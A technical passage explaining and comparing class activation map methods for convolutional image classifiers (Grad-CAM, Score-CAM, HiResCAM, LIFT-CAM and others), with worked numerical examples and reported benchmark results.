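| c | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 0 |

With the average as the baseline, d has the largest effect, and it is negative. This image contains less of d's pattern than an ordinary image does, so setting d to its average would raise the score by 3.2 points. With the other picture as the baseline, c accounts for almost all of the change in the score.

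The columns show different things, and none is the correct one. A baseline of zero shows what a map's activity adds to the score. A baseline of the average shows what sets this image apart from ordinary ones, and using the other image as the baseline shows why one scored 12.8 and the other 10. Ablation-CAM uses a baseline of zero, so its users get the first comparison even if they wanted one of the others.

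When researchers mask the image rather than a map, they have to choose what fills the hidden area. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) blur it, and mention fading to black as an alternative. Blurring keeps the colours and rough shapes, so some of the evidence may survive. Black removes more, but a filter may respond to the colour and outline of the black area itself.

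### Unfamiliar inputs

The network learned from complete images. Setting a map to zero or hiding most of an image gives the later layers input that never occurred in training, so part of the change in the score may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing evidence.

Desai and Ramaswamy's results for AlexNet could be an example of a network reacting badly to the mask itself. When they kept 20%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, the average fall in confidence was 76.38%, 77.19% and 76.62%. Keeping more of the image should have reduced the fall, as it did for VGG-16, where it went from 41.52% to 38.85% and then 34.45%. They suggest that AlexNet generalizes less well, but their data fit both explanations.

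Isolating a map is a more drastic change than removing one, because it takes away hundreds of maps instead of one. The two can also give opposite answers. The ReLU from the first section, with a bias of −10 and inputs of 9 and 2 from two maps, outputs 1. Removing either map reduces the output to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole point. Keeping either map alone also gives 0, so neither seems to contribute anything. (With maps that duplicate each other, it is removal that finds nothing.)

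Averaging the two answers gives each map half a point. For two maps, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join. With hundreds of maps, there are far too many orders to try. According to Eshghi and colleagues, LIFT-CAM approximates Shapley-style weights with DeepLIFT, which makes it fast but dependent on reference activations.

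### The cost of one run per map

Unlike Grad-CAM, removal and masking need a separate run for every map, which Feng and colleagues put at hundreds of passes per image. Ablation-CAM can reuse the maps and rerun only the later layers, but Score-CAM must rerun the whole network. Dekdegue and colleagues measured 4.036 seconds per ImageNet picture for Score-CAM and 0.028 for Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM took about 144 times as long.

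Most of the shortcuts test groups of maps. Ablation-CAM++ groups the maps recursively, according to Eshghi and colleagues. Cluster-CAM sorts them into a few clusters of similar maps, averages each cluster into one map, and masks the image with these averages. Its heatmap is a weighted difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring clusters, and ignores the others. This saves time, but the result no longer ranks individual maps.

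gScoreCAM, a method for the image-and-text model CLIP, takes another route. It selects the top channels by gradient and runs Score-CAM on those alone, which Eshghi and colleagues report is about eight times faster. This brings back the problem that removal was meant to solve, because a saturated map like c might never be selected.

### Searching for a sufficient set

Testing maps one at a time cannot show which maps are enough together, so Fong and colleagues searched for a set. They worked on a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels and multiplied each channel's map by a number between 0 and 1. They fixed how many channels to keep, then adjusted these numbers over 300 steps to maximize the class score. They repeated this for 21 set sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and picked the smallest set that still reached the original score.

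In their five examples, between 10 and 35 channels were enough. For a picture of an Ibizan hound, 10 of the 528 channels produced at least the same score as the full layer. They also averaged the selections over all the validation images of a class and found channels that seem specific to one class, such as one for chickadees and one for African elephants.

The other 518 channels may still have contributed to the hound score. The full score includes channels that count against the class, and the search can leave those out. Suppose ten channels add 20 points, a hundred others add 15, and the rest subtract 15. The ten channels alone match the full score of 20, although the hundred others contributed almost as much. A sufficient set can therefore omit channels that the network used.

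Fong and colleagues warn that searching for changes with a large effect on the output usually finds pathological ones that fool the network instead of revealing how it normally behaves. For images, they guard against this by allowing only smooth masks. Channels have no natural order, so smoothness is undefined for a mask over them, and the search over channels restricts only their number.

The method also uses gradients, but only to guide the search as it adjusts the mask. The score with the selected channels determines whether the set is sufficient. Trying every set size takes 6,300 optimization steps per image, far more than the 528 removals needed to test the channels one by one. The heatmap sums the raw activations of the selected channels, so it depends on their arbitrary scale too.

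### FD-CAM's mixed weights

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) combine removal with gradients in *FD-CAM* because they found that removal distinguishes classes poorly. In one of their images, VGG16 gives "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%. They argue that when a class scores this low, removing a map barely changes the score, so the resulting weights carry little information about the class.

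They tested this on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with the pointing game, which measures how often the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside the box around the right object. Grad-CAM scored 81.20% and Ablation-CAM 58.19%. Their explanation for the gap is incomplete, because small changes can still have the right proportions. Negative class scores may be part of the reason. If the test divided by them, Ablation-CAM would have pointed at the wrong evidence for the classes with low scores.

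For each map, FD-CAM first finds the 5% of maps in the layer that are most similar to it. It switches this group off and records the drop in the score, then switches everything else off and records the score that the group achieves alone. The average of the two is the map's removal score. FD-CAM scales the gradient weights and the removal scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

weight = gradient · exp(removal) − 0.5

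This is what happens in the four-map example if each map forms a group of its own:

| Map | Gradient, scaled | Removal score, scaled | FD-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.49 |
| b | 0.38 | 1 | 0.52 |
| c | 0 | 0.81 | −0.50 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Map c ranks last again because the formula multiplies its high removal score by a gradient of zero. Map d scores almost as high as b, although it contributes least. A real layer also has maps with negative gradients, so c would no longer be at the bottom of the scale and the distortion would probably be smaller. Still, multiplying the two measures lets an error in the gradient override a correct removal score.

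Li and colleagues report a pointing-game rate of 83.70% for FD-CAM. They also revealed each image's pixels in order of brightness in the heatmap, deleted them in the same order, and subtracted the average class probability during deletion from the average during insertion. Higher is better:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.4240 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4489 |
| FD-CAM, switching single maps off | 0.4176 |
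| FD-CAM, switching groups off | 0.4376 |
| FD-CAM without the −0.5 | 0.4393 |
| FD-CAM, complete | 0.4533 |

Combining gradients with the removal of single maps did worse than using either alone. Grouping the maps helped, and so did testing each group by itself. But subtracting 0.5 improved the result by 0.0140, about three times FD-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM, and Li and colleagues chose that constant because it worked. Dekdegue and colleagues criticize the formula as a heuristic tuned for performance rather than derived from a principle.

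### Fusion-CAM and other recent hybrids

Fusion-CAM combines finished heatmaps instead of weights: a Grad-CAM heatmap without the lowest 10% of its values, and a Score-CAM heatmap. To decide how much each should count, it masks the image with the heatmap and measures how far the class score rises above the score of a black image. It adds the two heatmaps with these weights, and then merges the sum with the Score-CAM heatmap pixel by pixel. If the two values at a pixel are L₁ and L₂, their similarity is 1 − |L₁ − L₂|, and the result is

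similarity · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − similarity) · (L₁ + L₂)/2

Where the two maps agree, the formula takes the higher value, and where they disagree it moves towards the average, but only a little. It simplifies to max(L₁, L₂) − (L₁ − L₂)²/2, so values of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.88, and values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.72, well above their average of 0.6. Fusion-CAM therefore behaves much like a pixel-by-pixel maximum, which tends to make the bright areas larger.

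That helps explain Fusion-CAM's results on ImageNet with ResNet-50. When Dekdegue and colleagues masked each image with its heatmap, the average loss of confidence was 13.25% for Fusion-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. A larger bright area leaves more of the image visible, and Fusion-CAM also chooses its weights using nearly the same measurement. Grad-CAM did slightly better when they deleted the brightest pixels first, a test in which covering a large area was no advantage. The average remaining probability was 18.23% for Grad-CAM and 19.26% for Fusion-CAM. In the masking test, simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM heatmaps, without Fusion-CAM's later steps, reduced the average loss of confidence to 17.96%.

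ScoreCAM++ changes Score-CAM's mask instead. Scaling every map to run from 0 to 1 can blur the difference between its important and unimportant values, so ScoreCAM++ passes the values through a steeper function, usually tanh. Eshghi and colleagues report that this sharply reduces the loss of confidence on VGG-19. A sharper mask may isolate a region of the image better, but the weight still measures the importance of that region rather than of the map itself.

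## The objection that one weight cannot serve a whole map

Nearly all the methods discussed so far give each activation map a single weight. *Poly-CAM* (2022) notes that most heatmap methods share this formula and differ only in how they choose the weight. But later layers may amplify one part of a map and ignore another, and then no single weight describes how they use the map. The four-map example can't show this problem because it represents each map by one number.

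### A map with two positions

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every map, so the same pattern can affect the network's output differently depending on where it occurs. Suppose a map has two positions, left and right, with activations of 6 and 2. The later layers multiply the left activation by 0 and the right one by 4, so the gradients are 0 and 4. Grad-CAM averages them and gets a weight of 2 for the whole map.

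| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gradient | 0 | 4 | |
| True contribution | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 2) | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| XGrad-CAM (weight 1) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Grad-CAM doubles the map's total and puts three quarters of it at the position that the later layers do not use. XGrad-CAM sets its weight so that the total matches that of gradient × activation, but it still puts three quarters of that total at the unused position.

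No other weight would do better, because a weight of w gives 6w and 2w, so the left position always looks three times as important as the right. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this as the basic fault of averaging. Each map's part of the heatmap has to keep the map's own pattern, with its signs reversed if the weight is negative.

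Averaging the gradients can even make a map that counts against a class appear to support it, as *MetaCAM* (2023) also points out. If a map has activations of 9 and 1, with gradients of −1 and 3, it contributes −9 + 3 = −6 points to the class score. But the average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM adds a total of 10 to the heatmap.

### The error in the total

For ranking maps, only the totals matter, and a short formula gives the error in Grad-CAM's. Let a map have n positions with activations Aᵢ and gradients gᵢ, and write Ā and ḡ for their averages. Split each gradient into ḡ + (gᵢ − ḡ) and each activation into Ā + (Aᵢ − Ā), then multiply them and add up the products. The mixed terms vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

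Σ gᵢAᵢ = n · ḡ · Ā + Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(Aᵢ − Ā)

The last sum is n times the covariance of gradient and activation, which is positive when the two tend to be high in the same places and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The term n · ḡ · Ā is the map's total in the Grad-CAM heatmap, so this total differs from the map's gradient × activation total by n times the covariance.

In the example, n · ḡ · Ā is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The gradients deviate from their average by −2 and 2, and the activations by 2 and −2, so the products of the paired deviations are both −4. Adding them to 16 gives 8, the correct total.

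Grad-CAM overrates a map that is strongest where the later layers use it least, and this can change how the maps rank. For example, a second map with activations of 3 and 3 and gradients of 2 and 2 has the same gradient weight as the first map, 2. The second map contributes 12 points and the first contributes 8, but Grad-CAM gives the second map 12 and the first 16.

When the covariance between a map's activations and gradients is zero, Grad-CAM gets the map's total contribution right but may still assign it to the wrong positions. For example, if two positions have activations of 5 and 5 and gradients of 0 and 4, their contributions are 0 and 20, but Grad-CAM shows 10 and 10. Grad-CAM is guaranteed to get both the total and the positions right only if the gradient is the same at every position, as it is in a CAM network.

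### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) kept one weight per map but tried to improve the average used to compute it. They noticed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class, and they attributed this to the size of the area where each map is active.

In their example, three maps of 80 positions are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The activation and the gradient are both 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest pattern almost vanishes from the heatmap, although each of its positions adds as much to the score as any other active position. Grad-CAM gives the map with the largest pattern a total of 2.8 instead of 15, and the map with the smallest 0.05 instead of 2. The covariance error is in the opposite direction here because the maps are active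 exactly where the later layers use them.

A weight of 1 for every map would be correct at every position. (XGrad-CAM also arrives at this weight.) Grad-CAM++ uses

weight of map k = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ · ReLU(∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

where the ReLU discards negative gradients and αᵢⱼ says how much each position counts. In the example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set α to one divided by the number of active positions, so all three weights become 1. For real networks, they derive α from the requirement that the weighted maps add up to the output Y. They take Y to be the exponential of the class score S, which gives them the higher derivatives they need. In a ReLU network, the result simplifies to

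αᵢⱼ = 1 / (2 + gᵢⱼ · ΣA)

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of S at that position and ΣA is the sum of the map's activations.

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) reject this derivation. Each class supplies only one equation, but every position of every map has its own unknown α, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation reaches a single answer by differentiating as if α did not depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides, which gives α = 2x instead of α = x. The choice of the exponential is also arbitrary, since exp(2S) would be just as legitimate and would produce different values of α.

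They also found that the formula makes little difference in practice. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, gᵢⱼ · ΣA is usually small compared with 2, so α stays close to 1/2. For one image, most values were between about 0.48 and 0.53, and the same pattern held over 10,000 photographs. Rescaling the heatmap removes any constant factor, so the result is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with its negative gradients set to zero. In rare cases the denominator of α came close to zero, and α reached extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000.

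If α is nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ can correct only slightly for the differences in footprint size that motivated it. If the gradient at each active position in the example is 0.01 instead of 1, gᵢⱼ · ΣA for the largest map is 0.15, near the top of the range that Lerma and Lucas observed for most positions in that image. The formula then gives weights in the ratio 7.0 : 2.0 : 1, compared with 7.5 : 2 : 1 for Grad-CAM.

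Grad-CAM++ nevertheless did better than Grad-CAM when Chattopadhyay and colleagues masked images with the heatmaps and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, the average drop with VGG16 was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, it was 28.90% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.36% for Grad-CAM. The improvement seems to come from discarding negative gradients. When they included negative gradients, the drop for Grad-CAM++ on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 19.53% to 32.43%, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54%.

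Discarding negative gradients is hard to justify as a way of measuring contribution. It raises the average for the map with gradients of −1 and 3 from 1 to 1.5, even though that map lowers the score. It may also enlarge the bright area, which helps in a masking test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked for this by keeping the same share of pixels for both methods, and Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every share. The size of the bright area therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the test measures which regions look like the class, and a method can do well on it while giving individual maps too much weight.

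### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin give up the average altogether. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the maps:

heatmap value at (i, j) = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) · Aᵏᵢⱼ

This is gradient × activation without the sum over positions. In the two-position example it gives 0 and 8, the true contributions.

They prove that this is exact for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer. The class score is then

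S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wᵏᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

with a separate weight for every position of every map. The gradient with respect to an activation is its weight, whatever the image, so the heatmap value at (i, j) is Σₖ wᵏᵢⱼAᵏᵢⱼ. That is the part of the score that comes from this position. The values add up to S − b, and setting all the maps to zero at one position lowers the score by the value shown there. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee even in this simple network, because it replaces the weights within each map by their average.

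If the network averages each map before the fully connected layer, all the weights within a map are equal, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this kind. The objection to a single weight per map therefore does not apply at the last convolutional layer of these common classifiers. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step.

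On these variants, they measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The zeros follow from the proof, which equates the locations used with the HiResCAM heatmap, so they are not an experimental finding. Grad-CAM's distances show that its heatmaps differ from the correct ones, but it is hard to say whether 3.03 is a large difference.

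People who judge heatmaps by eye might still prefer Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps without telling them which method produced each one. For 18 of 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's heatmap as the one focused on the object, and for 16 they more often chose it as the larger one. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, with scores of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant.

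Draelos and Carin don't count this overlap as evidence of correctness, because a network may recognize trains by their tracks. They suggest that Grad-CAM covers more of the object because averaging spreads the heat beyond the places the network used. The wider coverage helps with outlining the object but can mislead someone checking the network. In two of their examples, where a network had found lung abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

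### LayerCAM

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses a separate gradient for each position, but does so to locate objects more precisely. The last convolutional layer has few positions, so its heatmaps are coarse. LayerCAM combines heatmaps from several depths, and *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) says it is meant to make better use of the shallow layers.

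LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. In the two-position example, the result is still 0 and 8. For the map that contributes −9 and 3, LayerCAM shows 0 and 3, so a map that lowers the class score by 6 points overall appears only to raise it. This may be harmless for finding an object, but it makes LayerCAM unsuitable for ranking maps by contribution.

HiResCAM and LayerCAM are easy to confuse. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM applies a ReLU only to the finished sum of the maps, so evidence for and against the class can cancel at a position. *MetaCAM* instead describes HiResCAM as applying a ReLU to each map's products before adding up the maps, which is the same as LayerCAM if the activations are never negative.

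The best argument for keeping a single weight is that averaging reduces noise. *Poly-CAM* objects that methods like LayerCAM carry the noise of the gradients into the heatmap. Averaging over 196 positions smooths out some of that noise but introduces the errors described above. This may be worthwhile in early layers, where gradients are noisiest, but in a network with a single fully connected layer, the gradients at the last maps are just that layer's weights, so there is no noise to remove.

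### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2024) tested the objection on a network where part of the correct answer is known in advance. They trained their variant of VGG16 on ImageNet. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set every weight from the lower nine of each map's fourteen rows to zero, so only the top five rows could influence the output.

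These five rows depend on more than the top five fourteenths of the image, because each position in a deep map draws on a wide patch of pixels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. They call this area the dead zone. The network still worked well, and its first answer was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. The drop may be small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

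They then made two sets of 100 images, with one image per animal class in each set. Every image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another, and cropped them to fit.

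A correct heatmap for this network would be dark in the dead zone. To measure how far each method fell short of this, they squared the heatmap's values, added up the squares in the dead zone, and took the square root. They then divided the result by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. The table gives the average ratios, multiplied by 100. The figures for Opti-CAM, which finds its weights by optimization, come from *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025).

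| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the fraction of the heatmap's squared brightness that lies in the dead zone, not a percentage of the total heat. An evenly bright heatmap would have 54/224 of its squared brightness there and score 49. Eigen-CAM scores slightly more, as one might expect from a method that doesn't use the later layers. A score of 22.7 means that the fraction is about 5%, which is much less than for an even heatmap but can be enough to light up an animal that had no influence on the answer.

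The results for Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM matter most because neither method uses gradients. Both did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, and the gap is small compared with the variation between images (13.4 points for Grad-CAM and 9.9 for Ablation-CAM).

Suppose a map detects the fur of both animals, but the later layers use only the upper animal's fur. Ablation-CAM correctly measures how much the score drops when the map is removed, but it then multiplies the whole map by the resulting weight, so the heatmap highlights the lower animal too. Score-CAM's weight also depends only on the visible part of the upper region, because nothing in the dead zone can change the score, but the method still applies that weight to the whole map. The fault therefore lies in using a single weight for each map, as well as in the gradient.

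This also means the experiment tests heatmaps, not rankings of maps. Ranking the maps by the points lost when each is removed would be correct even for this network. An error arises only when someone spreads a map's contribution over its positions in proportion to activation.

The test undercounts the heat that the methods that fail it place at positions the later layers ignore. The cut removes nine of the fourteen rows in each map, but the ratio counts only heat in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which correspond to fewer than four rows of the map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't count heat in the other removed rows, because the network can still use the pixels there through the map rows above.

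### The theorem for untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM should be expected to highlight unused regions in a simple network before any training. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the heatmap at a position is at least

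((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

where the maps have h by w positions before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under that position. It is positive unless the patch is completely black, so the expected heat is positive even in the half that the network ignores.

The theorem proves less than it might seem to, because the positive average comes from the final ReLU. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer reverses the sign of every Grad-CAM weight and leaves the maps unchanged, so positive and negative totals are equally likely at any position. The expected value would therefore be zero if the ReLU did not set the negative totals to zero. Because the heatmap in the unused half is random, a given position there should light up in about half of all such networks.

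Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. They defend it by citing work showing that networks often stay close to their starting point during training, and by noting that a single final layer has been standard since ResNet. The second defence is weaker because ResNet averages each map before that layer, which gives every position the same weight, so no part of a map can be cut off in this way. The experiment with the trained VGG16 is better evidence.

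### What HiResCAM leaves unsolved

HiResCAM was guaranteed to score 0.0 in this experiment. The weights from the lower rows are zero by construction, so the gradients there are zero for every image. HiResCAM multiplies by these gradients, so its result there is also zero. LayerCAM would also score zero at that layer, even though it ignores negative evidence. The experiment shows that the other methods tested are wrong about the dead zone, but it doesn't test whether HiResCAM is right about the rest of the image.

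The proof does not cover the rest of the image either, because the trained network has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Draelos and Carin state that HiResCAM offers no guarantee for such networks, and that they know of no gradient-based method that offers one and also reliably distinguishes between classes. For sensitive uses, they recommend a network that ends in one fully connected layer, with or without averaging before it.

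A position in a map can also depend on pixels outside the area it covers when the map is enlarged. In the VGG16 variant, HiResCAM's heat can only appear in about the top 80 rows of pixels, because only the top five rows of the maps have nonzero gradients, but the network can use the top 170 rows. The middle of the image therefore stays dark in the heatmap even if the network relied on it.

HiResCAM has the same saturation problem as gradient × activation. In the first example, the left position's gradient would also be zero if the later layers capped its effect, as they do with map c. HiResCAM would still give 0 and 8, even though removing the left position would now lower the score. Applying integrated gradients to each position separately can distinguish the two cases. Removing one activation at a time would also work in this example, but the VGG16 variant would need 50,176 removals for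 its last convolutional layer alone.

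## Where the views part: maps that duplicate or compensate for one another

In the four-map example, removing a map gives the same answer as adding up slopes along a path from zero, because the maps don't interact. In real networks, several maps may carry the same information, and some units switch on only when another switches off. The two measures then disagree, and it isn't always obvious which one to prefer.

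### Two maps that do the same job

Suppose maps e and f both detect dog ears, and the class score is

score = 5 · min(e + f, 1)

with e = f = 1. The sum is 2, well past the cap, so the score is 5 and both gradients are 0. Gradient × activation is therefore 0 for both maps. Removing e leaves f, which reaches the cap by itself, so removal gives e a contribution of 0 as well, and the same goes for f. Yet removing both costs all 5 points.

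The gradient and removal both fail here, whereas only the gradient failed for the saturated map c. The path integral does better because it raises the two maps together. Each has a slope of 5 until both reach 0.5 and a slope of 0 after that, so each gets 2.5 points.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) compare this situation to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused his death.

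The removal result still holds for e alone, so an engineer who wants a smaller network can delete e without any loss. But also deleting f, based on the same test, causes problems.

### A map with a backup

Now take a map m with a value of 4 and the score

score = m + ReLU(3 − m)

Suppose the score is m + ReLU(3 − m), where m is a map's activation and equals 4. The ReLU term is a backup that becomes active when m falls below 3. At m = 4 its input is −1, so it outputs 0 and the score is 4. The gradient with respect to m is 1, which makes gradient × activation 4. But setting m to zero raises the backup to 3, so the score falls by only 1. Integrating the gradient from m = 0 to m = 4 also gives 1, because the backup shrinks as fast as m grows until m reaches 3, and the score rises only between 3 and 4.

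| Measure | e | f | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Points lost if the map alone is set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Path integral from zero | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The 4 correctly gives the drop in score when m is removed and the backup stays at 0, because m supplied the whole score. Researchers call this the direct effect. The total effect, 1, also includes the rest of the network's response. An auditor tracing where the score came from needs the direct effect, but predicting what would happen without m requires the total effect.

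Gradient × activation matches the direct effect here only because the backup is off. With m = 2, the backup would output 1 and the slopes would cancel, so gradient × activation would be 0 even though m would still supply 2 of the 3 points.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with duplicates by testing each map in every possible company. Start with all the maps at zero, switch them on one at a time in some order, and record how many points map k adds when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

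φₖ = Σ (over sets T without k) [ |T|! (N − |T| − 1)! / N! ] · [ S(T and k) − S(T) ]

N is the number of maps, |T| is the number of maps in the set T, and S(T) is the class score when only the maps in T are on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the maps in T come before k.

Maps e and f have two possible orders. Whichever map comes first adds 5 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 2.5. Map m is alone in its example, so it has only one order and gets 1.

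Jung and Oh (2021) state in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that Shapley values are the only solution with three properties. The values add up to the original score minus the score with all maps off. An absent map has a value of zero. If a network changes so that a map adds at least as much to the score in every combination of maps as it did before, that map's value does not fall.

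The path integral and the Shapley value give the same results for e and f only because the two maps are equally strong. If e is 3 and f is 1, either one can still reach the cap alone, so the Shapley values stay at 2.5 each. The path integral gives e 3.75 and f 1.25, because e accounts for three quarters of the rise to the cap. The path integral scales down all the maps together, while the Shapley value switches each map fully on or off. I don't see anything in the network that determines which is the right way to define a map's absence.

 

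### LIFT-CAM

A real layer has too many orders to try, so Jung and Oh's method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT to approximate the Shapley values in a single backward pass. DeepLIFT replaces the ReLU's slope, which the gradient uses, with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the state in which all the maps are zero. The cap on e + f contains the term ReLU(e + f − 1), whose input rises from −1 to 1 and whose output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. The cap therefore passes on 1 − ½ = ½ of each map, and each gets 5 × ½ = 2.5 points. With e at 3, DeepLIFT gives 3.75 and 1.25, like the path integral. LIFT-CAM uses the sum of these contributions over a map's positions as the map's weight.

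When the later layers are linear, as in ResNet, the maps don't interact and LIFT-CAM's weights are exactly the Shapley values. For VGG16, Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders per image, which takes about 5 million runs of the later layers. They then measured the cosine similarity between these estimates and each method's weights. It is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. They used 500 images from each collection:

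| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

Grad-CAM's figures look worse than they should because the comparison is between a slope per unit of activation and a contribution in points. Multiplying each slope by its map's activation first would have been fairer. In ResNet, that product equals the Shapley value.

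The Ablation-CAM row shows that its weights are almost the same as Shapley values on ImageNet. This suggests that duplicates like e and f do not dominate the last layer of VGG16, because removing maps one at a time would give such duplicates weights near zero. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights, so it could miss duplicates of moderate importance. Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's slightly lower similarity to its weights not adding up to the score. Since cosine similarity does not depend on their total, the proportions of the weights must differ too.

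Better weights made only a modest difference to the heatmaps. When Jung and Oh used the heatmaps to mask 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the average loss of confidence was 31.89% for Grad-CAM, 29.41% for Ablation-CAM and 29.15% for LIFT-CAM. Shapley values estimated from 100 orders reduced it to 27.48%. Oddly, a single random order, which would give e either 5 points or none, also beat LIFT-CAM, at 28.16%. On PASCAL VOC, a single order did worse than LIFT-CAM, as expected. The losses were 22.93% for one order, 17.15% for LIFT-CAM and 16.71% for 100 orders. LIFT-CAM also multiplies each contribution by the map again, so it counts activation twice, as Ablation-CAM does.

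Cai takes the game-theoretic idea further and derives both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from a cooperative game. His own method, ShapleyCAM, expands the score to second order, using the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each map changes. For a score expanded in this way, the Shapley value of map k works out as

gₖAₖ − ½ Σⱼ Aₖ Hₖⱼ Aⱼ

where g is the slope, A the activation and H the Hessian. If the score is x·y and both maps equal 1, each gets 1 − ½ = ½, which is correct. But for e and f the score is flat, so the slopes and the Hessian are all zero and both maps get nothing. In a ReLU network, the extra term can only help if the method works with the probability after softmax.

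### Units that respond to one class

Redundancy may also explain a puzzling result about class-selective units, which respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. Morcos and colleagues (2018) deleted units from image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with each unit's selectivity. According to the summary in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), most units had little effect on accuracy when deleted, and the size of the effect had little to do with how selective the unit was.

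Averaging explains part of this. In a network with 100 classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 40 points on just one class, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore looked at the largest drop for any single class. Barrett and colleagues report that selectivity did correlate with this drop, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for their class, but many were unimportant.

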